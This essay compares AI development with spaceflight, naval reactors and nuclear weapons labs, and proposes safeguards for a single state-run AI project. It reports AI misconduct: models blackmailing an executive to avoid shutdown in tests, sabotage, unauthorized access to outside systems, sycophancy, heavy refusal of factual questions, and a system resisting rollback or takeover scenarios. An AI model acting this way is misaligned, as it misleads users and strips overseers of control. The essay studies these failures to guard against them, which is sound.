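Hardware development can also be fast. SpaceX lost four prototypes of its Starship rocket between December 2020 and March 2021, and landed a fifth intact in May. It could move quickly because nobody was aboard and its instruments recorded each failure. Reactor engineers sometimes worked the same way. In July 1954 a team in Idaho deliberately destroyed a small reactor called BORAX-I by ejecting a control rod, and learned that the explosion was stronger than they had predicted. So some of the advantage people attribute to software comes from having failures that hurt nobody.

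### Five days in April

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened day by day. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

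The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model when users gave its answers a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The combined version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had no measurement to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. Thiokol's engineers had been in a similar position the night before Challenger's launch. OpenAI now says it will block a release based on judgments like the testers', even when the numbers look good.

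The correction was impressively fast, but a fault in software also spreads quickly. About half a billion people a week were using ChatGPT, and restoring the old model didn't help anyone who had already taken the new one's advice. People can also become attached to a model, which makes it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many customers objected that the company brought the old model back for paying users within days. A sole developer would find it even harder to withdraw a model that ran hospitals and tax offices.

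New versions now arrive quickly too. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic followed Claude Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. At that rate, it would produce about 14 new versions in the 32 months that NASA needed to resume shuttle flights after the Challenger accident.

### Half an hour on one chip

Much of the learning can happen before release. A developer can reproduce a failure in a small model, try many remedies, and test each result in thousands of conversations. It can then give the new version to 1% of its users and watch for trouble. With half a billion users, that is five million people, so a fault that affects one user in 10,000 should turn up about 500 times. Someone still has to be looking for the fault, because users may like it, as OpenAI's trial users did when they encountered the sycophancy and rated it well.

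Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do the research. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, took on one known failure, such as deception or sycophancy. It read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the scores and tried again. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures studied while largely preserving the models' abilities. The methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimized for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the best agents.

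Half an hour on such a chip costs a few dollars at most. A space shuttle flight cost about $1.5 billion, if we divide the program's total spending by its 135 flights. No state program could try out ideas for anything close to a few dollars each.

But researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, and an agent can search for a remedy on its own only if a test can show whether the remedy worked. The paper's title includes the qualification "well-characterized," which is missing from the title of Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). A model that trains on one chip may also be a hundred times smaller than a frontier model, a gap that would take three 4.7-fold increases in size to close.

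Aircraft engineers have a way of knowing when results from a small model carry over. At low speeds, air flows around a scale model just as it flows around the real aircraft if both have the same Reynolds number,

Re = ρ*vL*/μ

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* its speed, *L* the length of the aircraft and μ the air's viscosity, or resistance to flowing. A one-tenth scale model therefore needs air ten times as dense at the same speed, and some wind tunnels are pressurized vessels for this reason. AI researchers have no equivalent number. They don't know what would have to stay the same for a small model's good behavior to guarantee a large one's.

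The largest training runs are also expensive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about a billion dollars. A developer that discovers a bad tendency from the first stage of training will rarely repeat that stage. It will usually try to correct the tendency with later, cheaper training, but the tendency may persist in situations the later training doesn't cover.

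### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models in 2025. In one test, a model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause and compared remedies. They concluded that Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that uses tools. In unfamiliar situations the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in the first stage of training, probably including science fiction about AI that turns on people. It misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

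The team then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each copy committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in tests of this kind.

| Extra training material | Amount | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
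| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Showing the model the reasons for good behavior helped a great deal, but ten thousand examples of that behavior barely helped. The most surprising success was material in which the AI advised a user who was in a difficult position. This material used no tools and didn't put the AI in the difficult position, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test.

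The difference was greater outside the test. In separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior, and the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

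In another experiment, the team trained a model on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The model resorted to blackmail in 19% of runs, down from 65%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

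This is good evidence that developers can find remedies that work beyond the cases they train on. But it comes mostly from Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work and lack systematic evidence that they will work at larger scales.

They also consider it risky to train on close copies of a test, because misbehavior then becomes harder to detect without becoming much rarer. Fast iteration adds to this danger even if no test material enters the training. Suppose that none of a developer's remedies works, and that an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one unsafe model has passed is

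1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A developer that releases the first version to pass its safety test will probably release an unsafe one that scored well. To guard against this, the developer needs a second test that nobody uses to choose among versions.

### When a repair doesn't spread

Seven months after that work, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a gloomier account of alignment training. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts can both be right, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious remedy did not generalize and had to look for ones that did. Lindsey's account summarizes more recent experience but does not report an experiment.

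Removing the cause of a fault can be just as difficult. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied Google models trained to imitate another model's answers. The models had acquired some bad behaviors, including blackmail in the same sort of contrived scenario and confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts from the training data did not stop these behaviors, but having a different model answer the same prompts did. Engels and Nanda still don't know what in the remaining examples transfers the behaviors. By contrast, once NASA's engineers had replaced the old booster joint, they could be sure it was gone.

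In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) present a mathematical model in which a trainer tells an agent, such as an AI or a new employee, what to do in certain situations. The agent obeys in those situations and follows its own preferences in all others, but the training may change those preferences. If the trainer knows the possible changes, and one of them would bring the agent into complete agreement with the trainer, a more malleable agent is better for the trainer. A trainer who doesn't know the possible changes, and wants a benefit that holds however the preferences change, can't count on any benefit outside the trained situations. If the trainer's objective is still more pessimistic, it may be best not to train the agent at all. Real neural networks are far messier than this model, but the result suggests that a developer needs to understand how training in some situations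 affects behavior in others before relying on it.

### Two percent a version

A simple calculation shows how much depends on learning. Say that the first version of a system has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, and that the developer learns enough from each version to halve the risk of the next. The total risk can never exceed

2% + 1% + 0.5% + … = 4%

however many versions follow. If failures go unseen and the developer learns nothing, every version carries the same 2%, and the chance of a disaster somewhere in 12 versions is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%.

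| Risk of each version compared with the one before | Total risk after 3 versions | Total risk after 12 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 10% lower | 5.3% | 13% |
| The same | 5.9% | 22% |
| 10% higher | 6.5% | 35% |

Releasing nine more versions adds almost no risk if the developer halves the risk each time, but it adds 16 percentage points if the developer learns nothing. Even a developer that is learning could end up in the last row, because each new model is more capable than the one before and may be able to do more damage.

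In this example the developer has to learn from lesser failures, since a disaster would end the series. Those failures have to be visible and survivable, as SpaceX's were, and the developer has to discover them soon enough. If a fault takes six months to appear and a new version goes out every two months, the developer will have released two more versions and be ready to release a third before it learns of the fault. No one read the record of Anthropic's January 2026 incident until August. By then the company had built Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

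Once a failure is known, a developer can react much faster than NASA could. A month after Anthropic disclosed its models' unauthorized access to outside systems, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had already made. It attributed the access to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. But the company had described both faults in documents it published with earlier models, so identifying them had not been enough to eliminate them.

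### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that learning from failure will stop working just when people need it most. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare superintelligence to three kinds of engineering. Like a space probe, it would be out of reach after launch. Like a nuclear reactor, it could run away faster than people can react, with little room between working and exploding. As in computer security, an intelligent adversary would look for the one case the designers had missed, but here the adversary could be the system itself. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* describes the task as getting useful work from such a system reliably and without catastrophe.

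Their argument rests on what people in the field call the first critical try. At some point an AI system will be able to take control from people permanently if it tries to. Until then, developers can survive their mistakes, but only because the systems they experiment on could not take control. The lessons from those experiments have to hold for a system that could, and if they don't, nobody gets another attempt. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise warns that a centralized project may be unable to solve alignment by trial and error, because losing control would be irreversible.

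Yudkowsky restates the case in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He points out that you can't learn whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because an intelligent thief would repay the ten.

The essay describes the loss of the Viking 1 lander, which NASA had designed to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, six years after the landing, engineers sent an update to protect the lander's aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. An AI developer's rollback has the same weakness. It works only while the developer controls the computers, and a capable system might interfere to avoid being replaced.

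Remote repairs have also saved spacecraft. After a memory chip failed on Voyager 1 in 2023, engineers 15 billion miles away moved the affected code to other parts of the memory, and the probe began sending readable data again the following spring. The ability to send corrections is clearly useful, but the Viking story is a good reason not to count on it after something has gone badly wrong.

### What earlier systems can teach

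Gradualists expect AI to improve in steps small enough that developers can learn about each system from the one before it. They mostly accept that there will still be a first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, agreed that people have to get alignment right on that try, but argued that they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. Earlier systems might also do much of the research needed to make later ones safe.

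Yudkowsky denies ever saying that people can learn nothing beforehand. A reader commenting on *Irretrievability* concluded that the two sides must disagree about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will still be true of stronger ones. That seems right, and it means experiments could partly answer the question.

Anthropic's experience with blackmail by its models supports both sides. Safety training that had worked for chatbots failed when the models became agents, which is the kind of failure Yudkowsky expects on a far larger scale. But it appeared in fictional tests and harmed nobody, and Claude Opus 4.5 later scored zero on the same tests, as a gradualist would have hoped. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

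Good behavior by today's models does little to settle the matter, since both sides expect it. Evidence can separate them only where they expect different things, and there are at least three places to look:

- **Remedies that last.** Hastings-Woodhouse suggests tracking whether methods for reducing deception and similar faults keep working as models grow. The methods of Chen and colleagues carried over to models 4.7 times larger, which is mild support for the gradualists. If remedies had to be reinvented with every generation, that would support Yudkowsky.
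- **Forecasts made in advance.** Before training a new model, a developer could write down how often it expects each fault to appear. If forecasts based on earlier models stayed accurate across several large jumps in ability, developers would have some reason to trust the next one. If the errors grew with the size of the jump, they would have a reason to stop.
- **Temptation.** Researchers could study whether good behavior holds up when a model believes that it could get away with behaving badly. The model would have to believe this sincerely, which is hard to arrange and harder to check when models so often suspect a test.

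The philosopher Joe Carlsmith combines parts of both views in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). He separates situations in which an AI could not succeed in going rogue from those in which it could. A developer would first make sure that the AI follows instructions in the safe situations and is not faking its good behavior there. The developer would then study how the AI's behavior carries over between safe situations, until they understood this well enough to predict what the AI would do in the dangerous ones.

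No experiment can fully rehearse the final step, but that step could be small. A developer could increase a system's ability and its access to the world a little at a time, and stop when a prediction failed. Yudkowsky would answer that even a small increase can make the system dangerous, and that nobody knows which increase will. But a prediction is more likely to hold after a small change than a large one, so smaller steps should still lower the risk.

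### What a monopoly would do with the time

A developer with no rivals could take small steps, such as keeping each version in use for a year before building the next. It could also fund slower kinds of research. Lindsey reports that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted much of its effort from a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully to work that should help safety now or within 18 months. That choice is sensible because there are recent incidents to investigate and models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, but a developer with more time might not have to make it.

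NASA used its monopoly differently. It planned to go from nine launches in 1985 to 24 a year by 1990, because it had promised its sponsors frequent, cheap flights. At that rate, about one launch every two weeks, NASA would have flown three or four more times after a joint failed in April 1985 and before Thiokol opened it.

In the early 2000s, Microsoft had close to a monopoly on personal computer software. In February 2002, after computer worms had infuriated its customers, it stopped developing Windows for about two months so that some 8,500 staff could look for security flaws. Few companies facing close competitors could have done that. But after its browser, Internet Explorer, had beaten its main rival, Microsoft went five years without releasing a major new version, from 2001 to 2006, while criminals exploited the old one's weaknesses. Firefox, a new competitor, helped to end the wait.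 So a dominant developer can stop to repair serious faults if enough people complain, but it can also neglect them because its customers have no good alternative. A long gap between versions therefore doesn't by itself show that a developer is being careful.

A sole AI developer would have less reason than OpenAI had in 2025 to train its model to flatter customers, since they could not switch to a more agreeable one. But it would still have a reason to please its sponsor. A sponsor that liked having its plans praised might rate a sycophantic model highly, as ChatGPT's trial users did, and would have no rival model to consult for a second opinion.

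Counting public releases may also be misleading, because a developer could release one model a year and still build hundreds internally. The half-hour training cycles of Chen and colleagues were for reducing known faults, but agents could use the same loop to make models more capable. New versions would then appear much faster than people could examine them. A government that wanted better intelligence analysis or cyberweapons might want each version as soon as it was ready.

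For these reasons a sole developer would probably release models to the public more slowly than today's companies do, but it might well iterate faster in private. To check, an inspector could measure how long each version used inside the project ran before its successor replaced it, and how long the faults found so far in those versions had taken to show up. If the first time were usually shorter, the developer would be replacing its models before it had learned what was wrong with them.

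## Which nuclear and spaceflight safeguards would work in a sole AI project?

An inspector who found that a project was replacing its models too quickly would need the power to slow it down. In the shuttle program, the managers responsible for the schedule also decided which safety rules could be relaxed. That decision can instead go to a technical authority, a person or office that controls the safety requirements, can refuse exceptions, and is not responsible for schedule or cost. The best-known examples are in the US Navy, which had as little domestic competition as NASA.

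### Rickover's reactors

Hyman Rickover, a Navy captain, set up the Naval Reactors program in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. The program designs the Navy's ship reactors, trains the crews and approves how they operate the reactors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the program with NASA and reports more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The accident rate implied by this record is at most about one in 1,800 reactor-years, by the same standard that put the shuttle's risk at up to 12% after 24 flights.

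The board credited Naval Reactors with habits that NASA lacked. Naval Reactors records the reason for every technical requirement, which nobody did for Chernobyl's operators. Its leaders ask for dissenting opinions, and if nobody dissents, managers have to look for the flaws themselves. Between 1996 and 2003, Naval Reactors taught more than 5,000 of its people about the loss of Challenger, while NASA made little use of its own accidents in training new engineers.

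The office could insist on all this because politicians protected it. The Navy twice passed Rickover over for promotion to rear admiral, and in 1953 senators held up other officers' promotions until it relented. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved the office's powers by executive order, and Congress later wrote them into law. Bowman (2003), then the director, explained in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* that the director serves eight years and holds senior posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Holding both posts makes it hard for either organization to overrule the director.

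### Keeping the water out

The submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive in April 1963. At its last overhaul, the shipyard had used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, on the condition that testing did not delay the vessel. About 14% of those tested were below standard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy thinks at least one joint burst during the dive, and salt spray shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The Navy thinks ice then blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

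Two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a deliberately narrow program that covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and what brings a flooding submarine back to the surface. A program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority for the requirements, and a safety office for auditing the work. Any of them can stop a submarine's certification. The Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence," meaning signed records of each weld, test and inspection, so work without a record does not count even if it was done well.

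The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Losses had already slowed to three in the 18 years after the Second World War, but at that rate the Navy would have lost six or seven more by 2003. It lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which the SUBSAFE program had not certified. The Navy also caught complacency in the program before it caused the loss of a submarine. Audits and a senior review in the mid-1980s found that people had begun to treat standards as goals, and the Challenger accident made the review more urgent.

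### What NASA did with the advice

NASA had many chances to copy the Navy's way of verifying compliance. After the Apollo 1 fire, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but the programs that those offices oversaw also funded them. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission asked for an independent office with direct authority over safety, and NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority. In 1990, congressional auditors found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the programs for money. Six weeks before Columbia broke up, the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) listed the Navy's method among the practices that NASA might adopt.

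By 2003 the shuttle program had granted itself more than 3,200 waivers for critical parts, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority, funded by headquarters, with sole power to grant waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

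NASA did create a technical authority, but that did not solve the problem. In 2024 thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule during its first crewed flight, and NASA brought the two astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule the next year. Investigators found that the propulsion system had been operating outside its qualified limits, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). They also described leaders as "overly risk-tolerant," Michigan Public (2026) reports. The agency's safety panel still lists technical authority among the factors behind the agency's biggest challenges, according to NASA. An AI project could likewise create such an office without changing who makes the decisions.

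### Who would write the rules for AI?

The Navy's engineers knew how much pressure the sea would put on a hull at a given depth. But nobody can write a comparable specification for an AI model's aims, and there is no unit for measuring how close its abilities are to being dangerous. An AI technical authority that had to certify a model as safe in general would therefore have almost nothing to enforce.

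SUBSAFE's narrow purpose suggests a more workable job for the authority: certifying what a model can access, that people can stop it, and that they can restore the previous version. Auditors could check the first two today, but not whether the previous version can be restored.

| Requirement | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|
| A model under test cannot reach the internet | Outside experts try to get out |
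| Nobody trains a model on its safety tests | Search the training data |
| Training never penalizes written reasoning | Inspect the training code and settings |
| Staff scan every new set of logs within a week | Read dated, signed records |
| Operators can restore the previous version within an hour | Run a timed drill |
| The model's aims match what its developers intended | Nobody agrees on what evidence would be enough |

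These rules are less dependable than the Navy's because a capable model might search for flaws in them, whereas water only presses on every joint. The authority would therefore have to revisit its requirements for every new model. The Navy managed similar revisions, changing its submarine safety criterion 37 times in the first 11 years while still enforcing it strictly. Signed records also prove only that people followed the rules, which may be insufficient.

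Finding people to run the office would be harder. Barkett and colleagues observe that the expertise to evaluate frontier systems builds up where people develop them, so the gap between developers and outsiders widens every year. Naval Reactors dealt with this by running its own laboratories. An AI authority would similarly need its own computers, its own interpretability researchers and full access to the weights. It should start hiring while several companies still employ the experts. A fixed eight-year term would protect its director from an impatient president, but OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2 eight years ago, so the director's knowledge could go stale.

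According to a Department of Energy transcript, a Naval Reactors speaker warned another safety board that the program's lessons "may not transfer" to organizations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience. That seems right for the reactor specifications, but the Navy's separation of powers looks easier to copy because it does not depend on physics.

### A second laboratory

Livermore was not much help to Los Alamos at first. Its founding director, Herbert York, was 30, and its first two test bombs, in the spring of 1953, fell so far short of their predicted power that one left part of its tower standing. The laboratory took years to become good enough to criticize anyone else's designs.

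Criticism from a second laboratory became more valuable after 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons and the laboratories could no longer settle disagreements with a test. In the late 1990s, for instance, Livermore reviewed the W76, a Los Alamos warhead, independently of its designers. Each laboratory's director also reports to the government every year on the warheads that laboratory is responsible for. AI developers are in a similar position because they cannot safely test whether a very capable system would take control if it could.

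But the two laboratories had interests in common. In 1978 President Carter was considering a complete ban on nuclear tests, which would have hurt both. Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, later said that he and his Livermore counterpart had changed Carter's mind. A second team is good at checking the first team's calculations but poor at checking ambitions they share.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried mutual review on a small scale. They tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed and published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, but that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Each company had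 designed its tests around its own concerns, so the exchange brought in methods that the other might not have tried. But it covered only already public models, and both companies had to agree to it.

A sole project could keep two teams training frontier models, but they might race each other, and they would have to split the computing power that the government meant to pool by centralizing AI development. Letting only one team train frontier models would take less computing power. The other team would receive every version early, try to draw out abilities that the builders had missed, and earn its budget and promotions by finding faults. It could train smaller models to keep up its skills.

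The benefit of a second team checking for faults would depend on how differently it worked from the first. If each team misses 20% of serious faults and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. If the second team misses half of the faults the first misses, because they learned the same methods, 10% will get past both.

NASA wanted two different ways of getting astronauts to orbit so that a fault in one would not ground it. NASASpaceflight reports that this goal sometimes led people to put the survival of the Starliner program ahead of safety. A sole AI project that values having a second team could make the same mistake, so it would need to be willing to close a bad second team and start another.

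### Investigators the project cannot call off

Accident boards found out more about the shuttle than NASA's own reviews had, but a board can start work only after someone declares an accident. NASA did not classify the Starliner flight as a serious mishap until February 2026, 20 months after launch. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed the delay on internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando (2026).

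American airlines don't decide which of their crashes are investigated. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the industry and its regulator, and publishes its findings. Barkett and colleagues want an equivalent for AI. Its investigators would have better evidence than wreckage, but a sole project would hold all of it on its own computers. The law would have to give investigators access before any incident and let them decide which incidents to investigate.

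They would also need to hear about near misses. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when they were free to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has since collected about two million reports. The aviation regulator pays for it, but NASA runs it and removes names from the reports, because pilots would not report their mistakes to an agency that could punish them. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

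Confidentiality would be harder to provide in a sole AI project. One pilot among hundreds of thousands can file a report without standing out, but perhaps six people would have worked on a particular training run. The reports would also contain secrets, so they would have to go to an outside office whose staff have security clearances. That office could still share what it learned across teams, as United's warning should have reached other airlines. An anonymous channel inside the organization is not enough. NASA had one, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that staff still had trouble getting dissenting views past the hierarchy.

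### Auditors with only one client

Audits are meant to find problems before they cause an incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims, using private information such as training records and staff interviews. Auditors would examine the whole organization, including models that only its staff use, and their findings would expire when the system changed.

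The proposal has four levels of assurance. Audits today reach the lowest level at best, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Those levels matter most for a sole developer, because outsiders would have no rival's results to compare with its claims.

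Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed voluntarily in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after the auditors start, so the auditors may at first have little to measure the companies against. Even so, auditors who see several companies will learn what good practice looks like, and a later monopoly could draw on their experience.

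Auditors of a sole AI developer would have only one possible client. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts when it had thousands of other clients, and Enron was paying it about $52 million a year. An auditor who could work for nobody else would find it even harder to object. The Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets before they launch Air Force satellites, offers a possible model. Its funding comes from the buyer, the Air Force, rather than from the rocket builders. In 2003 it had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. About 2.9% of the launches it reviewed failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones, though the rockets differed in other ways as well.

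A government that owned the AI project would be both its builder and its buyer, so the legislature would have to hire the auditors. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one who audited spending on the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

### Arguments that have to succeed

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to argue in writing, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use before taking the next step, whereas an auditor usually looks for something wrong. Columbia's engineers instead had to prove that the shuttle was in danger. NNSA, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, reviewed the lessons of Columbia and concluded that staff should prove operations safe. It left Naval Reactors out of the review because that office already had a strong safety program.

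A safety case depends on skeptical readers. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a recently completed safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the document had missed the key dangers, largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a similar problem in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance concealed what researchers called "uncomfortable knowledge."

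Nuclear engineers can calculate the risk of accidents too rare to measure directly by combining the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. American regulators, for example, want a large core meltdown to be less likely than one in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Showing that directly would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, and the Navy has only 5,500. Engineers can't calculate a neural network's risk this way because it has no parts with known failure rates.

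Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe several other arguments a developer could make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would stop the model if it tried, or that the model can be trusted not to try. The first is getting harder to make, now that models can break into well-defended networks. The second depends on monitoring and isolation, which have failed several times. The third requires developers to understand a model's aims much better than they do now.

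Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and would apply the rule anyway. The project would have to stop until someone could write one. Stopping would be right if the danger is as great as the rule assumes, but the sponsor would be tempted to accept a weaker argument. Barkett and colleagues therefore want the people who can halt a system to be independent of the people who can release it.

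### Pulling the cord

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to stop production. Hastings-Woodhouse would give technical staff the same power over a training run. To stop it, they would need to contact only one designated person, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A written justification would follow within the hour. Longer stops would need more senior approval, and a board would make the final decision.

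This safeguard should work better for AI than it did for rockets. NASA could not stop a shuttle in midair, but AI developers save copies of a model's weights throughout training and can resume from the latest one. If a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, stopping it for a day costs about $5 million. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the stop is worthwhile when its chance of preventing one is above about 1 in 200,000. An employee might stop a run to sabotage it, but the need for senior approval would keep such a stop short.

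### Seven features for one project

These halts are part of a larger design by Hastings-Woodhouse, who interviewed experts and proposed seven features for an AGI project directly controlled by the US government.

| Feature | Older model for it | What is harder with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules and a dissent channel | Urgent intelligence cables; dissent procedures at the nuclear regulator | Staff may not recognize a warning |
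| Pause protocols and safety cases | Toyota's cord; reactor licensing | A convincing case for restarting may not exist |
| A board with binding authority | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Experts disagree about what qualifies someone to judge the risk |
| Internal audit and a separate team that estimates risk | Inspectors general | No failure rates to calculate from |
| A division for intelligence and crisis planning | Pentagon planning offices | A rival's data center looks the same whatever it is training |
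| A project to verify international agreements | A joint US-Soviet test of monitoring methods in 1988 | Computation leaves no trace like enriched uranium |
| Limits on research done by AI | None in nuclear power or spaceflight | Research that runs 30 times faster could need 30 times as many hours of review |

The board matters most, because someone must be able to act on what the other features reveal. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each major step: starting to train a large model, moving to the later stage of training, using the model inside the project, and giving it access to more systems. Congress would give the board its authority by law, and its members would be civilian technical experts. The Manhattan Project's equivalent, the Interim Committee of 1945, only gave advice, and its four scientific advisers were not members. The board that now oversees safety at American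 nuclear weapons plants can demand an answer from the Department of Energy but cannot make the department agree.

The dissent channel would have to resolve each objection, not just record it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews an employee's technical objection, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a representative argue the case so that the objector can stay anonymous. Such a process might have given Columbia's engineers an answer, but probably not during the 16-day flight. AI staff would need the power to halt a run while the panel deliberated.

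### Checks that someone can cancel

Forethought's objection that a single project could abandon its own checks applies to all of these safeguards. It is easier for a government to dismiss a board than to get rid of a rival company. Recent history supports the objection. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in one night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the plaintiffs. In June Trump also removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the models for the AI board.

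Checks can also weaken without anyone abolishing them. In the 1990s NASA handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor and cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. An advisory panel reviewed the change in 1996 and found no unacceptable new risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that NASA was using past success to justify more risk.

The Navy's two programs have nevertheless lasted for decades inside a monopoly. Their legal protection helps, and the Navy has its own reasons to keep them. A reactor accident could close foreign ports to its ships, and submariners' lives depend on the safety certificate. An AI project's sponsor would also suffer from a disaster, but might not see the danger as clearly as a crew living aboard a nuclear submarine.

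Rivals are a weaker check than the objection implies, because they can inspect only what a company sells or chooses to show them. In the summer of 2025, shortly before Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over a breach of its terms, though it said it would still allow safety testing. Rivals also bring back the race that a monopoly is supposed to end. But they give customers and unhappy researchers somewhere else to go, which no board can do.

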